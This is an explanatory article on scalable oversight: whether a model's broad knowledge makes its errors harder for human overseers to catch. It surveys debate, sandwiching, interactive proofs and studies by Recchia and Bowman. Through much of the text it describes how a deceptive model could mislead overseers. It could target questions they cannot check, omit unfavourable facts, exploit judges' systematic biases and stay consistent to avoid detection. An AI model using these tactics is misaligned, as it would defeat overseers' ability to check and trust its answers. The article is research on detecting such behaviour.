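# Does Broad Factual Knowledge Make an AI Model's Misbehavior Harder to Detect?

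## What the question means and how detection is measured

Overseeing an AI language model means checking what it writes and deciding whether to accept it. This is harder when the model knows more about the subject than the person checking. Large models have learned from more medical and legal text than any doctor or lawyer could read, and AI safety researchers worry that such a model could give wrong answers, by accident or on purpose, that its users cannot recognise as wrong. It is less clear whether broad knowledge itself makes wrong answers harder to detect, because models that know more also tend to reason and argue better and write more smoothly.

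People can miss a model's error even after researching the question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid freelancers to judge answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had given to two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. One question concerned hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions. The correct answer was Option B, but GPT-4 picked the other option. The participant knew that the model was usually but not always right, did some online research, and decided that the evidence could be admitted because it met "the threshold of several exceptions", adding, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Few of these freelancers were lawyers. In the extended version of the study, Recchia,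 Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, 101 of 116 participants reported no professional experience of law.

Research can make this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose an answer states that a bystander's statement is admissible as an "excited utterance" because the bystander had just seen a car crash. This is a real exception to the hearsay rule, covering statements people make while still under the stress of a startling event. A non-lawyer who looks it up finds that the exception exists and that a crash counts as startling, and becomes more confident in the answer. A lawyer would ask when the bystander spoke, learn that it was the following afternoon, and reject the answer as wrong.

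### Overseers, gaps and the false positive rate

The freelancer in the hearsay case was an overseer, meaning the person or model that checks an AI system's output and accepts or rejects it. An overseer in an experiment who must pick the correct answer is called a judge. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the model knows about a subject and what its overseer knows. It depends on the subject and on who is checking. On hearsay, GPT-4 may know much more than a freelancer but less than a trial lawyer. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers check systems more capable than themselves.

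The basic measure of failed detection is the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts as correct. (A "positive" here is an acceptance, whereas in medical testing it is usually an alarm.) GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions that Recchia and colleagues used. An overseer who accepted every answer would be 75% accurate but have a false positive rate of 100%, since all twelve wrong answers would get through. Rejecting every answer would lower the false positive rate to zero, but accuracy would fall to 25%. The false positive rate therefore means little without the share of right answers that the overseer rejects, and readers may learn almost nothing about detection from a study that reports only overall accuracy.

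If the overseer cannot tell which outputs are wrong, someone else has to. To address this problem, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed an approach called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to get equally good programs from it by some other process. The other examples involve non-experts working on physics or economics questions, and translators who barely know one of the two languages.

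Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model without help from experts, who only mark the result at the end. For their first trial, they used exam questions with known answers instead of live experts. The design depends on finding people who know more than the model, which is getting difficult in some fields. When Salinas et al. (2026) had sixteen US law professors compare anonymous answers to questions from contracts courses, the professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about three times in four.

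Two other set-ups recur in this research. In consultancy, one model argues to a judge for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Assigning sides reliably produces arguments for false conclusions, but a model told to argue for a falsehood may do it badly, particularly if its developers trained it to be truthful. The hearsay study used a variant called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers, so any wrong answer it defended was its own error and not an assigned one.

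### Three kinds of misbehavior

Misbehavior here means output that is wrong but presented as right. The hearsay answer could have come from an honest error, a side effect of training, or deliberate deception. The overseer might see identical text in each case, but the effect of a knowledge gap probably differs between them.

In an honest error, the model is wrong about the law. Nothing selects the mistake for being hard to spot, so more knowledge should mostly help by reducing the number of mistakes. Those that remain may involve harder questions, where the overseer is weak too, and some will be consistent with one another. In an early experiment by Recchia and colleagues, several participants caught the model out by asking the same question in different ways until it contradicted itself. The researchers expect that tactic to fail against a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent.

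It can be hard to tell whether a model's error is honest. Bowman and colleagues treat a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples in the prompt or some extra training, gets it to perform well. By that standard, a model can "know" an answer that it fails to give when simply asked. Cotra's example was GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies but responded to a health question by playing "a strange improv game", in effect imitating a random person on the internet. There was no plan to mislead anyone. The developers had trained the model to continue text, and poor advice is a plausible continuation.

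Training on human approval can also produce misleading output. If people reward the answers they like, a model learns to produce those answers, including bad ones that people cannot tell from good ones. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought this was by far the most likely way for the approach to fail, leaving aside models that develop their own goals. The result would look good to its supervisors without being good. Another comment compares the situation to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where the owner knows little law and the lawyer knows little about what the business needs. The commenter argues that although people have had centuries to solve this problem, an owner who also knows the law still usually gets a better contract. Cotra agreed that the problem was a major one but expected attempts at sandwiching to help researchers move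 beyond plain human feedback.

The overseer's ignorance matters more than the model's knowledge for this kind of misbehavior. It occurs whenever the overseer approves of something false, even if the model intends nothing and doesn't contain the correct answer.

People who worry about a model that knows too much usually have deliberate deception in mind, where the model knows the right answer and gives a wrong one to mislead. Such a model fails at honesty, which is saying what one believes, but it can still be perfectly accurate, which means believing what is true. Researchers have measured the two separately. Knowledge could help a model deceive by giving it real exceptions to cite and by helping it keep a false account consistent under questioning. Cotra conceded that her suggested projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well during training and later turns on its overseers.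 She guessed that smaller instances of such treachery would show up first and that researchers could study those. Evidence about honest errors therefore applies only partly to deception.

### Knowledge and the abilities that grow with it

Broad factual knowledge is a store of facts across many subjects. Reasoning is the ability to combine facts into a conclusion, persuasive skill is the ability to change a reader's mind, and fluency is how smoothly a text reads, regardless of whether it is true. A newer, larger model usually has more of all four, so if overseers miss more of its errors than of an older, smaller model's, that comparison alone cannot show which of the four is responsible.

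Broad knowledge and strong reasoning don't always go together. Bowman and colleagues chose specialised exam questions because they expected their model to have a lot of relevant knowledge but be fairly bad at putting it together. The participants worked this out for themselves, learning to trust the model on facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. Even an overseer who knows far less than such a model can detect its misbehavior by following its reasoning and spotting a step that fails.

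The opposite also happens. One exam question in the same study asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer is authoritarian. The model readily described the experiment. When asked whether the laissez-faire style had produced the most work, it replied that this style had produced the least. When asked about the authoritarian style in a new conversation, it replied that this style was the least effective. The two replies conflict, and both were on the participant's screen. The participant chose "democratic", which was wrong.

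The model talked confidently about a famous experiment, and the participant, who could not check the claim, accepted it. The model's superior knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since it had none on the point that mattered. Bowman and colleagues explain such cases in much the same way, saying that plausible, confident falsehoods got past people who knew little about the field and had few ways to check.

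The example also shows that a knowledge gap widens both when the model learns more and when the overseer knows less. The second is much easier to arrange in an experiment. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time, or withholding some of the facts. Bowman and colleagues did something similar when they gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story that the model had in full. Designs like these keep the model fixed, including its style and reasoning, and can show what happens when an overseer knows less. They provide less evidence about what happens when a model learns more. To test that, an experimenter would have to change what the model knows without changing its other abilities, which is hard because the usual way to add knowledge is to train a bigger model.

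### Detection per error and total undetected errors

"Harder to detect" can mean that the overseer catches a smaller share of the errors or that more errors get past the overseer in total. Errors can become harder to detect in one sense and easier in the other. Suppose Model A answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong, while Model B knows more and gets only 5 wrong, but its errors are subtler.

| | Model A | Model B |
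|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 100 | 25 | 5 |
| Share of errors the overseer catches | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 15 | 1 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 4 |

The number of errors that pass is the total number of errors multiplied by the false positive rate. Each of Model B's errors is twice as likely to pass as one of Model A's, but Model B's accepted answers contain only 4 mistakes, compared with 10 for Model A. Even if the overseer caught none of Model B's errors, its accepted answers would still contain fewer mistakes than Model A's, because Model B makes only 5 errors in all.

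This depends on how far the error rate falls. If the extra knowledge had reduced Model B's errors only to 15, and the same 80% went undetected, the overseer would miss 12 and be worse off than with Model A. Counting errors this way also gives them all equal weight, though four undetected mistakes about drug doses could do more harm than ten about the dates of battles.

The larger problem with this reassurance is that it assumes errors occur only where the model lacks knowledge. Suppose the overseer can reliably check 80 of the 100 questions but not the other 20. If Model B's 5 errors are spread at random, about one will be among those 20. A model that could answer all 100 questions correctly but misleads deliberately can answer the 80 checkable questions correctly and give false answers to any or all of the other 20. The overseer would catch none of them and, seeing a perfect record, would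 have good reason to trust the model more. More knowledge would not reduce these errors, because ignorance did not cause them. A single false answer on the most important question could be enough, and an expert who rechecks 10 of the 100 answers at random would miss it 90% of the time.

Training on approval can sort errors in a similar way without anyone choosing which errors to keep. The overseer catches 15 of Model A's 25 errors. If further training removes exactly those 15, the overseer accepts all 10 that remain, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 100% even though the number of undetected errors has not changed. Model A may also learn some correct answers, but the rate rises because training removes only the errors the overseer catches. Real training removes errors imperfectly and can also add new ones that overseers like.

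A model that deliberately chooses where to make errors has to know the right answers, so that it can reliably avoid them, and which questions its overseer cannot check. Broad factual knowledge supplies the first. The second requires knowledge about the particular overseer, and a model could know a lot about evidence law but guess badly about what the person reading its answer had studied.

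## Theory: when more knowledge should help a model hide something

Broad knowledge should help a deceptive model defend its errors, as well as choose where to make them. Suppose a model invents a court decision to support a false claim about the law. A model with little legal knowledge may assign the case to a court that never hears such disputes, or date it before the statute it interprets. A careful reader could notice either slip without knowing whether the legal claim is true. A model that has learned from thousands of real decisions can pick a suitable court, a plausible year and the usual kind of reasoning. It can also keep the story consistent under questioning, because it has learned which other facts the invented case would have to fit.

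An overseer can detect an invented case by searching for it and finding no record. A knowledgeable model can avoid that risk through selective disclosure, stating only true facts and leaving out those that count against its conclusion. An overseer who checks every statement will find no false ones.

### Misleading with true facts

Suppose researchers have run ten equally good trials of a drug. Four suggest it prevents strokes and six suggest it does not. Each favorable trial doubles the odds that the drug works, and each unfavorable one halves them. The trials are independent, so these factors multiply.

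A judge who starts at even odds and hears only about the four favorable trials doubles the odds four times, to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the drug works. Hearing about the other six trials as well would halve the odds six times, to 1 to 4, or 20%. By omitting those six trials, the model misleads the judge without saying anything false.

A model can select only from the facts it knows. If it knew of just five of the ten trials, two favorable and three unfavorable, it could raise the judge's odds to 4 to 1 by reporting only the two favorable ones. An honest report of all five would give odds of 1 to 2, so the judge's odds would be 8 times too high. When the model knows all ten trials, it can make the odds 64 times too high.

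In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that selective disclosure fails against a sufficiently informed audience. They considered sellers who know their product's quality and can stay silent about it but cannot lie. If buyers know that the sellers have this information, they treat silence as bad news, so the seller with the best product speaks up. Buyers then assume that any silent seller's product is second best or worse, so the seller with the second-best product speaks up too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking.

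The same reasoning can protect the judge of the drug trials. If the judge knows that there were ten trials and that the model would have mentioned any favorable one, the judge can conclude that the missing six were unfavorable. A judge who expects fewer trials will correct less for the missing ones.

| Trials the judge expects | Missing trials counted as unfavorable | Resulting odds | Chance that the drug works |
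|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The judge in the last row has not read the missing trials and may know little about medicine. The judge only needed to know how many trials to expect, and a public trial register could supply that number. Many subjects have no such register. For example, a non-lawyer who reads four supporting precedents has little idea how many opposing ones a full answer would mention.

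Broad knowledge also makes a model's omissions more informative. A poorly informed adviser may leave out six trials because it has never heard of them, so an overseer can infer little about their results from the omission. If the overseer knows that the model has learned most of the medical literature, ignorance is a less likely explanation. But this helps only if the overseer notices that something is missing.

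### Adding an equally knowledgeable opponent

An overseer who doesn't know what is missing could get help from another model that does. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to debate each other, with a human judge choosing the winner, who is rewarded. In the drug example, the opponent would win by producing the six missing trials, which would bring the judge's odds to 1 to 4. This result would hold even if both models knew far more than the judge, as long as neither knew much more than the other.

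The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each setting. They warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Two copies of the same model are equally strong, but they also share gaps in knowledge, so neither will mention a trial that the model hasn't heard of. The judge also needs some way to confirm the evidence, so a debate about how a coin landed isn't useful if nobody can show the judge the coin.

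Irving and colleagues illustrated the idea with an experiment in which the debaters' only advantage over the judge was information. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw a whole handwritten digit. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. They could not fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 74.4% of the time in debates where the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when the liar had to commit at the start, although the judge then had to choose between only two digits instead of ten.

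Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for instance, could pass as an 8. The programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest program could not show that part of the 8 was missing. As with the drug trials, the judge needed to know what was absent.

A follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compared debate with one-sided advice. With a fixed judge, one-sided advice led to less accurate choices as the adviser became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed flat. Debate barely did better, though, than combining the judge's verdicts on several random sets of pixels. When the researchers trained the judge against the agents it would face, debate and one-sided advice were about equally effective. The disclosure results would suggest this, since a judge that has learned how an adviser selects evidence can allow for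 the selection without an opponent's help.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

The simplest use of an opponent is to supply missing facts. Irving and colleagues argue that debate could also let a judge settle questions far too large to check directly. They use an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge is a program that can do only quick calculations, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

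A judge working alone can solve only problems it can calculate quickly. With one adviser, it can also solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Adding an opponent lets it handle problems where the adviser's answer is right only if every possible objection fails, because the opponent will raise the best objection. Each further reply extends the range of problems the judge can handle. If the number of replies can grow with the length of the problem, debate can solve any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

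Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. It has to give a count for each half of the range, and it says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so the opponent challenges the second. The debater then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the opponent challenges the count for 13 to 16. The debater splits that into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. After one more challenge it has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 times 5.

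If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so the liar can choose which half contains the error but can't get rid of it. Four challenges are enough for 16 numbers, and thirty for a billion. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one candidate. The argument assumes that the judge does this without error and that the opponent knows the true count in every range.

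Many questions are harder to split. A debate follows one line of argument to a single disputed point, but the verdict on the drug depends on all ten trials. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when each trial can be counted separately. If the liar says there were four favorable trials and no others, the opponent can refute the summary by producing another trial. It is harder when the evidence overlaps, for example because several trials used the same patients, since counting each trial separately would then exaggerate the evidence. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), existing methods, including debate, have no good solution for combining correlated evidence.

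### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knew which half contained the lie. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that opponents in real debates often don't know where the lie is. They tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and identified the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can say where it is.

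A mathematical version uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and assert for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which, and there is no known fast way to do that. It can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, which a liar could also say about a long argument that is entirely correct.

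The liar doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so this kind of concealment does not require superior knowledge. The honest side may know a great deal and still be unable to show the judge the flaw. An experienced engineer might be sure that a bridge design will fail because she has seen many like it, but be unable to say which of four hundred calculations is wrong. Much of what a model has learned from data could likewise be a reliable guide to the answer but hard to turn into steps that a judge can check.

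One solution is to make the debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that under such rules the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in the form an AI uses can be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

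*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the opponent an easier job. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low and breaks that claim down in turn. After the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to settle directly. The prover scores points for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities, but only if it gets the direction right, and bigger errors earn more.

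Suppose one of the prover's ten claims is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still conclude that the whole argument fails, because it expects exactly one of the ten to be false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same tactic one level down, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it cannot locate.

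This also hurts some true arguments, since the estimator can cast a little doubt on every part of them too. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that withstands small doubts, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. They measure it with a number ρ (rho). If each part of the argument has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

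In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. By the same definition, a chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn its conclusion. The number of debates needed to give a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument. For three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100.

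If the prover has only an unstable argument, the method rejects it, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that machine-checked proofs could handle mathematical steps, which tend to be unstable. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also treats the person's judgment in the last round as correct by definition. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three additional authors found and fixed the error.

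### Checking one model with few human judgments

Debate needs a second model that will expose the first. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to do without one in *How to Avoid Debate* by using interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover must convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. In one example, a model writes a long contract. Only a person can say whether each passage is right, and having someone read the whole contract would cost too much. In a simplified version of the method, the model first commits to an answer for every passage. The verifier then picks a few passages at random and asks a person about them.

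This works if the verdict is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the individual judgments would not change it. Suppose the verdict can be false only if more than 5% of the model's answers are wrong. When it is false, sixty random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time, whether the contract has a thousand passages or a million. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method can work for every problem. If the verdict depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all.

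The method is therefore only as good as a random recheck at catching a single crucial falsehood. If one clause makes the contract worthless, checking sixty of a thousand passages would miss it 94% of the time. The method is better at catching a model whose false conclusion depends on many false details.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on an overseer's ability to save a model's state and restore it later. The verifier asks a question, resets the model and asks another, so the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. In a test based on the handwritten-digit game, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls to the judge, compared with up to 67 million to run the largest computation directly. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the reset does not reach. The method also requires a robust verdict and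 assumes the judge's answers are correct.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who sometimes makes mistakes when checking a claim. The person makes a series of checks, rejects the claim as soon as one fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. If a conference schedule breaks at least one of its 50 requirements, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the problem. Repeating the check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. Someone who does each check correctly 95% of the time would get through twenty checks without a mistake only 36% of the time.

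Zhang and colleagues can limit how often a false claim gets accepted, but only if someone knows in advance how likely each check is to pass a false claim and how often the person checking will make a mistake. A conference organizer can work out the first number by counting the requirements. A non-lawyer checking an answer about hearsay has no similar way to know how often a quick search would expose a wrong answer.

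### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

The proofs about debate assume that the result would be right if people could judge every step of the full argument. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving distinguishes random mistakes, which a method can overcome by asking more often, from systematic ones. Elsewhere, Irving points out that systematic bias can make the full argument reach the wrong result, even before debate shortens it.

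Suppose people misjudge 1% of questions. If their mistakes are random and independent, a majority vote of three people would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if everyone gets the same 1% wrong, voting doesn't help. A debater that knows which questions those are could try to steer every dispute toward them, and the judge's accuracy on the other 99% would offer little protection.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyzed this danger, which they called "judge hacking". According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A jury helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues gave most of a panel of identical AI judges the same false belief, majority voting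 preserved the error, and adding judges did not help.

To exploit such errors, a model needs knowledge of how people in general make mistakes. People have written at length about common misconceptions and biases, so broad factual knowledge probably includes many of them, even if the model has no information about the particular person reading its answer.

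## Experiments with non-experts who consult a model that knows more

How much an overseer can find out without the model's help depends on the subject. One measure of this is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023. They called it "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer the questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with doctorates scored 65%. Skilled non-experts with web access scored only 34%, and guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

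Models at first scored well below the experts but have since passed them. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score Artificial Analysis lists on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, at 96.3%. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the testing company Vals AI no longer runs the questions on new models (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

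Non-experts usually answer questions like these incorrectly, even after spending time searching, while the model is almost always right. Sandwiching also stops working, because the experts who are supposed to grade the result score lower than the model. But GPQA tests how well people answer questions on their own. Checking someone else's answer can be easier. For example, a person can follow a proof they could not have written. To measure how often people miss a model's errors, researchers have to show them the model's answers.

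### People and a model working together

Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with questions from two sources. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. QuALITY is a reading test based on short stories, and a five-minute limit kept people from reading the whole story. Participants could chat with the model as much as they liked but could not search the web.

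| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Pooled answers of four people using the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% (without the time limit) |

People using the model scored much higher than the model did alone or than they did without it. This was encouraging at the time because it suggested that people could get more correct answers through ordinary conversation with an unreliable model than by asking it directly.

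The experiment was small, with 100 questions in each condition and four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five people per task but excluded one from MMLU, who scored 84% without help, and one from QuALITY, who scored 89%. Those two outperformed the model, so they could not stand in for overseers who know less than it does. Unlike real overseers, the remaining participants saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn when to trust the model.

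Even so, they trusted the model too much on some questions. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% when working alone to 80% with the model, slightly above their accuracy of 75%. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the four participants' answers, the group was almost certain about 84 of the 100 questions and was right on 81% of those. The group was almost certain about 16 of its 22 wrong answers, so an overseer who rechecked only the doubtful ones would have missed most of the errors.

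### Deference as a strategy

Bowman and colleagues thought that people had gained by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts. Recchia and colleagues later found a pattern in the transcripts that fits a simpler explanation. On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper reports a larger difference, 3.61 messages against 5.80, in a replication that Bowman and colleagues had run with a stronger model.

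If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, longer conversations should have tended to go better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants instead answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, accepting its answers without testing them.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 MMLU questions and guesses among four options on the other 57. That person would get about 57 right, which is what people scored alone. If the person instead copies the model on those 57 questions, and the model is right on 57% of them, the total rises to about 76. The real participants scored 75%, which they could have achieved without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote.

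The match does not prove that people behaved this way, because the calculation assumes that they can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The extra messages may not have caused the mistakes either, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues say only that deference may explain some of the gain.

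The strategy stops working as models learn more. In the example, the model gets 43 of the 100 questions wrong. About 18 of those errors fall on questions the person can answer, so the person overrules them. The other 25 get through, for a false positive rate of about 57%. A better model might know everything the person knows and much else, and get only 10 questions wrong. All 10 errors would fall on questions where the person defers, so all 10 would get through, for a false positive rate of 100%. The pair would score 90%, the same as the model alone.

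In this case, broad knowledge makes each remaining error harder to detect because it removes the errors that the overseer could have recognised. This happens even if the model has no persuasive skill or intent to deceive. However, fewer errors get through in total, 10 instead of 25.

Deference explains the QuALITY result less well. People who have not read the story rarely know the answer in advance, so they have few answers of their own to keep before copying the rest from the model. The message counts fit this, at 4.53 for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones. People seem to have gained instead by checking the model's answers against the story. Bowman and colleagues quote one participant whose most reliable method was to ask the model for a passage containing the answer, then search the story to make sure the passage was there. When the model paraphrased, people searched for unusual words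 it had used, such as "radium gun", and read the surrounding text.

The model had the whole story. The participant had read almost none of it, but could check any one point in it within a few seconds. On MMLU, participants could rely only on the model and their own memory.

### When people know too little to answer for themselves

Recchia and colleagues tested what people could do without much knowledge of their own in an experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person received four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, but could not use the web. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. They told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right. Before talking to it, participants scored 55%,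 slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

People who questioned the model scored 69%, six percentage points lower than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. Another group read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. They scored 73%, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that from 75%.

These scores combine gains from catching the model's errors with losses from doubting its correct answers. Each of the 192 participants across both groups had one question that the model had answered wrongly. Participants got 72 of these questions right and the other 120 wrong, which implies a false positive rate of about 62%. They also got roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly wrong, so the losses were larger than the gains. The model may have caused some of these losses, since GPT-3.5 did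 not always support in conversation the answer it had given when asked directly.

People who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The arguments seem to have made people more cautious about the model in general. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not read the arguments. Because the model was usually right, this caution also made their stated probabilities less accurate overall. Full debates, with several rounds and a judge, are a stronger version of the same idea.

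### Catching errors by drawing out contradictions

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant had overcome a wrong answer. Many had little to do with checking. In 20, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time and did not clearly contradict itself afterwards. In 12 others, the participant had apparently chosen the right answer by mistake, broken the rules by consulting an outside source, already known the answer, or learned nothing useful from the conversation.

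In the remaining 40 cases, about one in five of the model's 192 errors, questioning the model seems to have exposed the problem. Participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. The contradictions helped mostly by making participants less confident in the model's first answers.

The instructions had encouraged this. They warned that the assistant tended not to contradict itself within a conversation and would often shape later replies to fit an earlier mistake. Participants could press a reset button to clear its memory of the conversation. They could then ask about a single fact from its explanation, or ask a separate true-or-false question about each answer, and check whether its new replies matched its earlier ones.

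This technique works best on a model that is guessing. Suppose GPT-3.5 is unsure about a point of law and picks Option A in 60% of fresh conversations and Option B in the rest. Someone who asks in five fresh conversations has a 91% chance of seeing both answers. The disagreement shows that the model is unsure, though not which answer is right. If the model picks Option A 98% of the time, the chance of seeing a disagreement falls to about 10%, even if Option A is wrong.

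A model that knows more should guess less often, so its remaining errors are more likely to come from something it has learned firmly, such as a mistake that many textbooks repeat. It would make the same mistake in every fresh conversation. A deceptive model that knew the right answer could also give the same false answer every time. In both cases, an overseer who had learned to look for contradictions would find none and might take this as a sign that the answer was true.

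Recchia and colleagues did not test the method of looking for contradictions on models with different amounts of knowledge. They used the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4's score on GPQA was less than half that of the best current models. Measuring how often a newer model contradicts itself on the questions it gets wrong would be fairly easy. A fall in that rate would show that overseers had lost one of the few methods that worked in this experiment.

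The researchers also tried to automate the participants' methods. They gave GPT-3.5 a sample of each person's questioning and told it to imitate the approach on 72 new questions, where it normally scored 75%. Some participants had been offered a bonus if this raised the score by ten points. Nobody earned it, though one participant's conversations raised the score to 84.9%. These conversations were particularly long, and they seem to have worked by getting the model to reconsider its first answer in more steps. Reconsidering can correct a mistake, but it gives an overseer little help against a model that is withholding the right answer.

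### Research that strengthens the wrong belief

The participants in that experiment had about seven minutes per question and nothing to check the model against. In their main experiment, which included the hearsay question, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

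Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, these included questions about the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options. The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 had scored 75%, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers.

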